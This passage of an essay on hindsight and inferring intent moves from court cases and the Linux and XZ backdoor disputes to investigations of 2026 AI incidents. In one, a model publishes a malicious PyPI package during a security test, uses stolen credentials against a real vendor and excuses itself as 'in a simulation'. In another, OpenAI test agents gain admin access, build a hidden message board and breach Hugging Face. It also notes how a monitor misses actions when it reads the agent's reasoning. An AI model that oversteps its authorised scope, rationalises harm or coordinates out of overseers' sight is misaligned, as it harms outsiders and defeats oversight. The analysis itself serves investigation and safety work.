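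*0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625*

A later event, the second ball, has properly changed Group 2's estimate of what Group 1 knew beforehand, from 50% to 62.5%. If Group 2 could read Group 1's notes, it would learn nothing more from the second ball about what Group 1 had seen.

Both of Sanchirico's conditions often hold for an AI agent. The backup run may have seen exactly what the token gave access to, and investigators can't rely on the agent's own account. Sanchirico also criticizes many experiments for not separating rational updating from bias. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, for example, jurors could reasonably have assumed that the city, which ran the bridge, knew more about the danger than came out in testimony.

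The drawbridge figures allow a rough estimate of how much rational updating might explain. In the group that judged before any flood, 24% of people put the yearly risk of a flood at 16% on average, and the other 76% put it at 7%. Suppose a juror gives those two risks the same 24% and 76% chances of being right. Learning of one flood should then raise the 24% to about 42%. About 57% of the jurors found against the city, so rational updating might account for roughly half the gap between 24% and 57%. The calculation treats a divided group as one undecided person, and it concerns the true risk instead of what the city could have known, so it probably makes the jurors look more rational than they were.

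Sanchirico grants that people may update rationally and then go too far. He would call what Fischhoff's students did plainly irrational, because they could not recover their own earlier view when asked for it. Like Peters, though, he warns that removing the bias could make verdicts worse. His reason is that the excess updating might make up for people updating too little in other ways.

Wittlin adds evidence that hindsight matters mainly in close cases. In a study of an unlawful search, 92% of mock jurors sided with the person searched when they did not know what the police had found, and 83% still did after learning that it was incriminating evidence.

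### Accidents that keep happening

Knowing something is different from wanting it, and Wittlin treats mental state as a fact that outcomes can also help prove. If an excellent marksman hits someone from a hundred feet away, the hit is strong evidence of intent, because intent explains it better than carelessness does. If a terrible marksman does so, intent may not be the better explanation, and the hit is weak evidence of it, because he was unlikely to succeed even if he tried.

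Repeated events can be evidence of purpose even when one alone could be an accident. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore imagined a hunter who hears a companion's bullet pass his head. The hunter can put this down to bad aim. If it happens again soon afterwards, and a third bullet hits him, he will conclude that the companion is shooting at him. Lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of chances. It depends on how likely it is that the same kind of accident would keep happening to one person.

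The best-known English example is *R v Smith* (1915). Bessie Mundy drowned in her bath in 1912, shortly after making a will in favour of George Joseph Smith, who had married her bigamously. An inquest found that her death was an accident. Two more women who had gone through a marriage ceremony with Smith died in their baths, in December 1913 and December 1914, and he stood to gain from their life insurance. The prosecution charged him only with Mundy's murder but told the jury about all three deaths. The judge explained that a man may benefit from one accident, but when similar accidents keep benefiting him, the repetition suggests that he planned them. The jury convicted Smith, and the appeal court upheld the verdict.

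The deaths of 1913 and 1914 were evidence about what Smith did in 1912, even though they could not have caused it. Such a series of deaths is far more likely if a man is drowning his wives for money than if he is an unlucky widower.

This reasoning is dangerous, and the law restricts it. The judge told the jurors to use the later deaths only to decide whether Mundy's was an accident, and the appeal court noted that there was a case against Smith even without them. Similarly, prosecutors in American federal courts can't use a defendant's other acts to show bad character and argue that the defendant acted in keeping with it, but they can use them to show intent, a plan or the absence of a mistake. A judge can still exclude them if the risk of unfair prejudice is too great. According to *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations*, white-collar criminal law has weaker protections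 against hindsight than negligence and securities law.

The other danger is getting the arithmetic wrong. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one death, 1 in 8,543, which was wrong because a family that has lost one baby may carry an unknown genetic or environmental risk that makes a second death more likely. The figure also meant little without an estimate of how rarely mothers murder two babies. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results.

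### Four features that make a later use telling

These cases suggest that a later use is stronger evidence of an approved step's purpose if the step was fitted to that particular use, if the agent gave something up to take it, if the task did not need it, or if the agent repeatedly took similar steps. Each feature strengthens the evidence mainly by making the step less likely in an ordinary run.

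The table continues the token example, using the same invented numbers. One run in 100 is a setup run, and later misuse is six times as likely after a setup run as after an ordinary one.

| What the run did | Setup runs that do it | Ordinary runs that do it | Likelihood ratio of the step | Probability of setup after the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved a token the backups need | 90% | 30% | 3 | 15% |
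| Saved a token the backups never use | 90% | 3% | 30 | 65% |
| Got past two refusals to save the token | 50% | 2% | 25 | 60% |
| Created a login that opens only the customer records | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 92% |
| Saved three tokens on three occasions, each save independent | 73% | 2.7% | 27 | 62% |
| The same, if one ordinary run in ten saves every token | 73% | 11% | 6.6 | 29% |

Saving a token that the backups never use is suspicious because the most common innocent reason for saving one, that the job needs it, doesn't apply. Careless pasting and trained habit are still possible explanations, and the 3% in the table has to account for both. Investigators should measure that figure by counting how often the same model saves credentials on jobs where they are useless. If it does so 40% of the time, the ratio falls to about 2.

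A sacrifice is harder to judge as evidence of purpose in an agent than in a person. A burglar who rents the flat next door for six months has spent money he would not have spent for nothing. An agent doesn't bear the expense of its extra steps, and an overeager one will try ten ways around an error message out of persistence. Extra steps are stronger evidence when they used up something the agent normally protects, such as time it needed to finish the task before a deadline.

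A specific step can be good evidence of purpose even if few setup runs would take it. A run aimed at getting the customer records could do so in many ways, so it would be fairly unlikely to create the customer-records login in particular, but a backup job has hardly any reason to create that login. The investigator has to check that the step itself is specific, because after a breach it is easy to describe a general-purpose token as "the key to the customer records", which is accurate but leaves out everything else the token opens.

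Repeated saves are weaker evidence than they seem because they may not be independent, which is also why squaring misled the jury in Clark's case. If the saves are independent, three of them give a ratio of 27. But if a tenth of ordinary runs save every token they meet, most of the ordinary runs with three saves come from that group, and the ratio is under 7. With these numbers, further saves would never raise it above that. A better test is whether the agent saves tokens selectively, since an agent that saves out of habit would keep all kinds of tokens, and one preparing to open customer records has more reason to keep the tokens that open them.

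The ratios in the table should not be multiplied together. A needless step is often also costly and specific, so the second and third features may add little once the first is counted.

### The Minnesota patches

In 2021, Linux kernel developers had to judge hundreds of approved steps in this way. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and contributors improve it by sending patches, which maintainers review before accepting. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed patches and test whether reviewers would catch them. They called these "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code). After seven months of silence, a member of the same group sent some poor patches in April 2021. "Many assumed that trickery was afoot," according to the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University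 of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021).

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped taking patches from the university and proposed undoing 190 already accepted into the kernel, with 68 more to check by hand. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that another developer had reread four accepted patches by one member of the group and found that three added security holes. That rereading took place after the group had come under suspicion and covered far fewer patches than the full re-review, which covered 435 commits.

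| Result of the re-review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or undone | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

About 80% of the patches were correct and about 15% had been faulty. Whether 15% is suspicious depends on how often honest patches of this kind are wrong. Before the results, Jason, a developer on the kernel mailing list, had written that an error rate below about 10% would be unremarkable for people working from automated bug-finding tools, who often can't test their fixes. The measured rate is somewhat higher, but his figure was informal and the two counts may not cover the same things. Sabotage and hurried work with such tools both produce faulty patches, so the faults alone are weak evidence of sabotage.

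Evidence from before the quarrel was more useful. Mason and colleagues matched most of the commits to a series of published bug-finding projects, so those commits had an ordinary purpose at the time. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota said that only four patches belonged to the deliberate study and that the others were sent in good faith. The university was defending itself, but the earlier records support its account.

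One patch shows how a suspicious feature can mislead. Five patches, not four, had come from the false names, and an honest fix doesn't need a false name. The researchers said the fifth, from "James Bond", was a genuine attempt to fix a bug, sent from a computer they had already set up for the study. Mason and colleagues found evidence to support this: the function it changed was on a list of bugs from another of the group's papers, and someone in the group had earlier tried to fix it under a real name. The false name was left over from the setup for the study.

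The opposite mistake was also possible. Of the four patches in the study, reviewers rejected or ignored the faulty ones and accepted the other, which turned out to be valid. The researchers had meant it to introduce a flaw but misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. Somebody judging by results would have classed it with the honest patches. The maintainers removed it anyway because of the false name, and the report counts it among the 39 that needed fixing.

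The email address was also a poor guide to intent. The 190 proposed reversals targeted commits from the university's addresses, but the deliberately flawed patches had come from Gmail accounts, as an objector quoted in a reply on the kernel mailing list pointed out. Undoing suspect changes until someone has checked them may still be a sensible precaution, because it protects users whatever the author intended, and developers can reverse it much more easily than they can withdraw an accusation. But the text accompanying the reversals said that commits from the university's addresses had been submitted in "bad faith". Cook (2021), replying on the list for the advisory board, agreed that the wording was poor and should have separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones.

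### The XZ Utils contributor

In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, who writes as Larhzu, reports in *xz backdoor* (2024) that a contributor known as Jia Tan created and signed the two releases that contained it. Jia Tan had been helping the project for more than two years and had become a co-maintainer. Developers then had to re-examine everything the account had done.

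People reviewing the earlier XZ changes had much more reason from the start to suspect bad intent than the Linux kernel developers had, because the account that made those changes had also signed the backdoored releases. In the University of Minnesota case, the proven deception involved a handful of patches, and suspicion spread from there to colleagues and to years of earlier work.

Velvindron (2024) reported on a security mailing list that Jia Tan's earlier commits had disabled a protection that limits what a program can do, and Collin restored it. On its own, the change might have been a mistake of the kind honest developers often make. But the project did not need the protection switched off, an attacker would benefit, and Jia Tan had planted a backdoor elsewhere. Together, these facts make a deliberate change by far the better explanation, though they don't prove what Jia Tan was thinking.

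Other readings failed within days. Colomar (2024) studied the time zones recorded with the commits in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*. Most pointed to one region, and Colomar suspected that the exceptions came from trips to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied that many of the odd commits named Collin as the committer and looked like patches that Collin had handled in the usual way. Two days later Colomar reported a mistake. Some of the recent time stamps seemed to come from Jia Tan reordering Collin's own commits with a setting that copied their original dates. Vegard Nossum, another developer, attributed the oddities to "normal boring maintainer edits" and urged people to wait for Collin's account.

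The time-zone theory had none of the four features. A trip abroad would leave such a stamp, but so would handling other people's patches, which happens constantly. Colomar had been looking for signs of an intelligence agency and found something that could be one, but a search of a long enough record usually turns up something like that. To Colomar's credit, others could check the theory because it was specific and the records were public.

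The purpose of Jia Tan's ordinary help remains uncertain. In *A backdoor in xz*, LWN reader helsleym (2024) noted that Collin had once mentioned how much Jia Tan was helping off the public mailing list. This had probably seemed innocuous at the time, helsleym wrote, but with hindsight looked like a significant part of the attack. It may have been, but most maintainers also use private messages to work with people they trust. Several people had pressed Collin on the public list to accept patches faster or share control. Many observers now suspect that they were part of the same operation, but the evidence is mainly the timing and what the pressure achieved.

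Collin found nothing malicious or suspicious in the project's two sister repositories, one of which included harmless commits by Jia Tan. That doesn't show that Jia Tan was honest when he made them. An attacker who needs a maintainer's trust has to do good work, so harmless patches are about as likely from an infiltrator as from a volunteer. The backdoor shows what the account was doing by early 2024. It is also some evidence of an earlier plan, because people who plan such an attack are far more likely to carry it out than volunteers are to turn to it later. But a volunteer who changed sides or lost control of the account in 2023 could have left the same patches in 2022 as someone who intended the attack from the start.

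## The Claude Mythos 5 incident, where the plan was written down

Developers had Jia Tan's early patches but not the reasons behind them, so they could only infer what the patches were for. Anthropic had both the actions and the reasons when it investigated Claude Mythos 5, then one of its most capable models, which published a harmful software package on the real internet during a security test in 2026. The model had written out its plan more than 1,300 actions before it published anything, so the purpose of the steps in between is fairly clear. It is much less clear whether the model knew that the internet was real, and Anthropic changed its account of that within six weeks.

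### From a sealed exercise to the open internet

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was misconfigured and did have internet access. The model ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what it could do.

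Nobody approved the model's actions one by one. The exercise served as standing permission to attack, and the prompt never listed the systems it covered. The only limit was a false statement that there was no internet access, which described the network instead of setting a rule. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks its testing partners to write such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

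The model worked out from the exercise's documents that the fictional company's machines would install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It decided to publish a package there that would send back the login details it needed. Anthropic's September assessment numbers the model's actions, so the order of events is easy to follow.

| Actions | What the model did |
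|---|---|
| About 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60–69 | Settled on the plan to publish a harmful package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers, because it needed an address to register with PyPI |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number to register an email address, and briefly for money to pay for one |
| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collected login details and used some of them on a real company |
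| 1,685–1,881 | Worked on a second harmful package until the session ran out of time |

PyPI removed the package within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware.

### What the registrations were for

Around action 400, an agent in a hacking exercise was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. A reviewer who saw that step without the earlier transcript might suspect theft, or an agent gathering resources for itself. The agent's reasoning at actions 60 to 69 gives a more mundane explanation. It wanted the phone number to get an email address, the email address to open a PyPI account, and the account to publish the package.

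A reader can recognize the attempted registrations as deliberate setup without knowing how the session ended. If it had crashed at action 1,000, no outsider would have installed anything, but a reader could still have said what the registrations were for.

The model's conduct supports taking its written plan at face value, though such plans can mislead. When one way of getting an email address failed, it looked for another, and it kept doing so for more than a thousand actions. A more direct test would be to delete the plan from this transcript and see whether the model still tries to register accounts in replays. Anthropic's edits tested other things, mainly signs that the internet was real.

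When Anthropic interrupted a replay at action 81 and asked the model why it was going ahead, the model answered that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act. That is correct, and an approver who saw only the registration could have learned little from it.

Knowing the purpose of the steps does not settle whether they were wrong. Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended publishing the package as the solution. If the registry had been simulated, the same steps taken for the same purpose would have been ordinary work. They became an attack on strangers because the registry was real, and how much to fault the model depends on whether it thought the registry was real.

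### The security vendor's credentials

One security vendor's scanner leaked its own login details while installing the package, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. An investigator who started from that result would find a package designed to collect login details, a vendor that had installed it, and an intruder in the vendor's database soon afterwards. The investigator would naturally conclude that the model had built the package to break into the vendor.

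That conclusion would be wrong. The plan was aimed at the fictional company, and according to Anthropic's July account, the model did not know that the vendor existed when it uploaded the package. It deliberately set out to collect login details from its assigned target. It got the vendor's details by accident and decided to use them after the package was out. Afterwards it went back to preparing another harmful package, which suggests that the vendor's database was not its goal.

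The vendor was still a foreseeable victim, since anyone who publishes software in a public registry can expect strangers to install it. An investigator could therefore fault the model for recklessness towards outsiders without claiming that it had planned to attack the vendor. Luck also limited the damage, because the same plan would probably have done more harm if ordinary developers had installed the package instead of malware scanners.

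A harmless result can mislead investigators too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. To find out how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how far each went towards attacking an outsider (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

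Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but their reasoning differed. The main reason GPT-5.5 gave for not completing an attack was some practical obstacle, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might well go further if the obstacles were lower, so the two models' equal results may not mean they are equally safe. This comparison depends on stated reasons, which were often mixed. Newer Claude models also often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which may have made them more careful.

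### Anthropic's July and September accounts

In July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 believed the registry was part of the simulation. Anthropic judged the three incidents it had found, which involved three different models, to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs an agent and carries out its actions.) But Anthropic also reported that, early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". The model then dismissed this worry, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The same day, the Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated that the model had uploaded the package believing it was in a simulation.

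By the end of August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents partly to motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It still listed two questions as unanswered, whether the models had realized they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. In the September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. It said it made this mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, having found them on 24 July and published on 30 July.

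In both July and September, Anthropic found that the model was trying to solve the exercise and had no goal beyond it. Investigators could check the stated plan against the model's next thousand actions, but they could not use those actions to tell whether it sincerely believed the internet was a simulation, because it would have registered the same accounts if it were using the idea as an excuse. In five places the model noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, although it wrote none of these notes while considering a harmful action.

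Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Their experiments mostly addressed narrower questions, such as whether the model could recognise the signs of a real internet and whether those signs affected what it did.

### The same evidence, shown piece by piece

To test recognition, Anthropic took the outputs that the model had received during the run and showed each one, without any context, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly read new evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of about 300 outputs, so the comparison seems to cover only part of the run.)

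The gap shows that the model could recognise the signs but that something about its situation kept it from doing so. It does not show that an unbiased agent would have reached 79%. Nobody had told the copies that they were in a simulation, and designers try to make simulations look real, so the model had good reason to discount a realistic detail. The copies also had to answer the question, while the model in the run could carry on without considering it. The experiment is evidence about belief, not purpose.

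The model's specific arguments are better evidence of bias. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer whom it described as a simulated persona. When researchers asked it about this in replays, it argued, among other things, that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file is about as likely to be there if the maintainer is human. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They knew that the maintainer was real when they made the list, so they may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. But Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model they tested, and hindsight doesn't explain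 that difference as easily.

### Editing the transcript to find the motive

Anthropic also used resampling to test which facts the model's actions depended on, much like the comparison in formal tests of intention. It restarted the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when the model was about to commit to the plan. At each point it added signs that the systems were real or signs that they were fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

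At action 67, the model noted that its target might be real in about 11% of replays, and the signs of a real system raised that share to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant for the exercise, in about 45% of replays whichever signs it saw. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, and again the signs made no clear difference.

Anthropic then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With this line added, no replay published the package by the original route, though in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. This is the best experimental evidence in the case of the model's purpose. A model that wanted to harm PyPI's users would have had no reason to stop or to look for a simulated registry. The result fits a model that was trying to finish the exercise and was not careful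 enough about outsiders to stop when it had strong but indirect evidence that the host was real. It does not rule out that the line also made the model suspect someone was checking on it.

The same method gave different results for the other two models in the July account. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

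| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Contacted the real site in 67% of replays, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | Contacted the site in 23%, mostly only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Never contacted the site |
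| Research model | Replaced the real company with an obviously fake one | Backed off in 0% of replays, against 5.5% with no change |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | Backed off in every replay |

Opus 4.7's mistake was about authorisation. It said openly that the company was real, so more proof of that didn't change its behaviour, while a sign that it lacked permission mostly stopped it. For the research model, the 5.5% shows how misleading a single transcript can be. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model usually carried on for at least the next ten actions.

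Resampling also gives a rough idea of how ordinary a step is. At action 67, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of replays. Given the same transcript, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined every time, and most of the other models declined more than half the time. So not every capable agent would have committed to the plan in that position. However, these other models were continuing Mythos 5's work for a single turn, and might have behaved differently in a run of their own.

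### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic also inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues partly because it was already doing so.

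The plan explains why the model began looking for an email address at action 85, but by action 1,000 it may have been continuing partly out of momentum. Investigators therefore shouldn't assume that a later step reflects a new decision just because it serves the plan.

The decline from 90% to 40% probably overstates how quickly a reminder wears off. Anthropic placed the reminder three turns back by inserting it into an existing transcript, so the model saw a record in which it had apparently read the reminder and continued. The first result suggests that this would seldom happen in a live run, because the model would usually have stopped at once. Even so, a single instruction at the start of a task is weak protection if the agent then works for hours.

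### What the model said when asked

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That share was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package. It jumped to about 40% after action 1,690, when a summary replaced the run's full history for the second time. Signs of a real internet kept accumulating throughout, so the strength of the evidence can't explain this pattern.

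The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers when Anthropic asked an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model holds such concerns back from people, but the model may also have taken the private note as an invitation to confess. When the model had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In the exchange at action 81, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

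The model writes these answers as new text, in response to a question that was never part of the run. They can show that its statements are unstable, but they can't establish what it thought at action 81. They are evidence about belief, and they show why Anthropic should not have relied on a single set of statements in July.

AISI's replays show a wider gap between what the model said and what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes that a long run carries forward from its earlier work, adding facts that implied the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With sixteen, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

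In these replays, a reviewer who only asked the model whether the attack was acceptable would have learned almost nothing about what it was going to do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this. They also point out that the chain of thought and the answers both come from the model under investigation, so both are hard to verify.

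### Reading the model's internal state

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works, so they do not depend on the model's own account. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of description, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

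The model's reasoning mentioned a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the model had not written this. With the template lens, uncertainty words such as "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparison text. The model may therefore have had doubts that it did not write down.

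Anthropic calls these results weak. The autoencoders' descriptions can include invented details, and some are ambiguous. One was that a "real" payment page had loaded, which might just mean that the page worked. The lens figures differ by a factor of 1.4, so even if they are accurate, they should change an investigator's view very little.

The autoencoder output also suggested that the model was rationalising in 103 of its 2,430 reassuring answers (4%). One description, for example, was that the model was building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so this may just be an accurate description of the text. For the research model, Anthropic found such signs in 10 of 210 answers in which the model continued, and no reliable sign in answers in which it stopped. If the second group was the 15 remaining answers to the same question, there would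 be about a 50% chance of finding none even if the true rates were equal.

### Stated reasons and the monitor

The chain of thought is the best evidence of the model's plan, but it also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and recklessness after the fact. When the transcript included the reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to judge them permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Claude Code's checker, which never sees an agent's reasoning, would have blocked 66% of the actions.

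A reviewer could therefore first judge what the agent did from its actions alone, then read its reasoning to find out why. In this transcript, the actions would show that a real registry had received a harmful package, and the reasoning would show that the model had published it to reach a fictional company. The reviewer would then need evidence from outside the model's own text to support the claim that nothing was real.

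The claim may partly be a trained habit. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake, which was true at the time. But these excuses became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently. Anthropic found no single cause.

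Anthropic found that one of its own decisions probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. Anthropic released the other version because employees preferred using it and its safety scores were only slightly lower. Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. This is the kind of management decision that Nguyen and colleagues want inquiries to examine.

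### Investigators who knew the ending

Anthropic's investigators knew from the start that the package had been published and that strangers had installed it. They found the incident by searching for cases of internet access after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and they knew the result when they chose which moments to study. The model's remark at action 60 that a service worked, whether simulated or real, looks like indifference to a reader who knows about the vendor's database, but it might look like an ordinary practical note to someone who had read only the first 60 actions.

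Hindsight does not explain why Anthropic's judgment became harsher, because Anthropic already knew the ending in July. By September it had done more work and run experiments that compared replays with different evidence. Those comparisons are fairly safe from hindsight bias, since the investigators knew the ending in every condition. Anthropic also trusts the comparisons more than any single rate, because other AI models classified most of the results.

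Anthropic was judging its own model both times. An operational failure was the more comfortable finding in July, and by September AISI had reported a second incident with the same model. Anthropic has published the transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the plan. They could show the first few hundred actions to people who have not heard of the incident and ask what the registrations were for. If they said the registrations were for the package, that would be good evidence that the plan is as plain as it now seems.

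Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published findings on the Mythos 5 incident by early December 2026. In an October paper for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's wider claims about risk, but they worked only from Anthropic's own August report. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review of the attack on the maintainer.

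## The OpenAI message board and what earlier agents left behind

Claude Mythos 5 wrote down its plan and carried it out in a single run. The incident that prompted Anthropic to search its own records is harder to interpret because it grew out of many agents' work over more than two months, and none of them planned it from the start. In July 2026, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known weakness that it must exploit to retrieve a flag.

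OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But it let them install software from Artifactory, a package store on its own network, and they used the store to communicate. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI traced the first files agents left there to the spring, when it was still training some of the models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
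| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to the store, the earliest that OpenAI has found |
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and left a file there |
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store, partly with the help of the notes |
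| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the store; staff who investigated an alert advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Agent traffic brought the store down; OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents started a new message board in the rebuilt store |
| 10–13 July | Agents shared leaked Hugging Face logins and broke into the company's systems |
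| 19 July | Agents running a different model used material left in the store to regain administrator access |

### How the notes began

The 8 May agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. It attacked the store to get at them, which was well outside its task, but the file it left there was only a by-product.

It is not clear that the file led to anything. Four days later, a different agent needed a file that its task had left out, supposed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and wrote a note in the store asking for it. OpenAI does not say that this agent had seen the earlier file. The main account leaves out the file of 20 April, but the table of events at the end of the technical report lists it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. In that list,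 one agent discovers that it can write files to the store, and a few days later another uses the store to ask for help. OpenAI's account establishes the order of these two events but not that the first caused the second, though it is easy to read them that way.

The agent that wrote the note of 12 May hoped someone would upload the missing file, though it wrote in its reasoning that this was unlikely. The note was therefore deliberate setup for obtaining one file, but not for a message board or for an attack on another company two months later.

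From 13 May, other agents exploring the store found notes like this one and replied or added requests of their own, which was opportunistic reuse. They used login details that OpenAI had given them for installing packages and did not have to exploit any weakness. OpenAI's standing permission therefore covered the notes, although nobody there had expected agents to write to one another.

OpenAI later searched its training records and found rare cases of a similar pattern. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone, and began using the system to collaborate. This can happen without any agent planning it, because a recorded answer looks the same whether its author meant it as a reminder or a message.

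OpenAI gives no counts for these cases. Its technical report says that agents "often" wrote the notes for memory or testing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day, says the notes were "usually" a form of memory. The 12 May note does not fit the pattern well, because its author was asking for help from the start.

The July board came closer to it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the board's origin from the agents' transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could create folders in the rebuilt store, and it made several to see whether this would help it cheat. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was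 impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same store. It then realised that folder names could carry messages and posted a request for help.

The agent had made the first folders to test the store, and its transcript shows when it thought of another use for them. Someone who had only the store's records, and knew that agents later sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, would probably mistake the test folders for the first step in building a message board.

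PHASEONE10841 did not realize that it had set off the other agents' posting. It concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time. It also did not know that a smaller board had already existed for about five hours. Agents invented personal mailboxes more than once, too. The first, created on 9 July, never received a message, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the agent that created another five hours later did not copy it, so an investigator who assumed that the earliest mailbox was the source of the later ones would probably be wrong.

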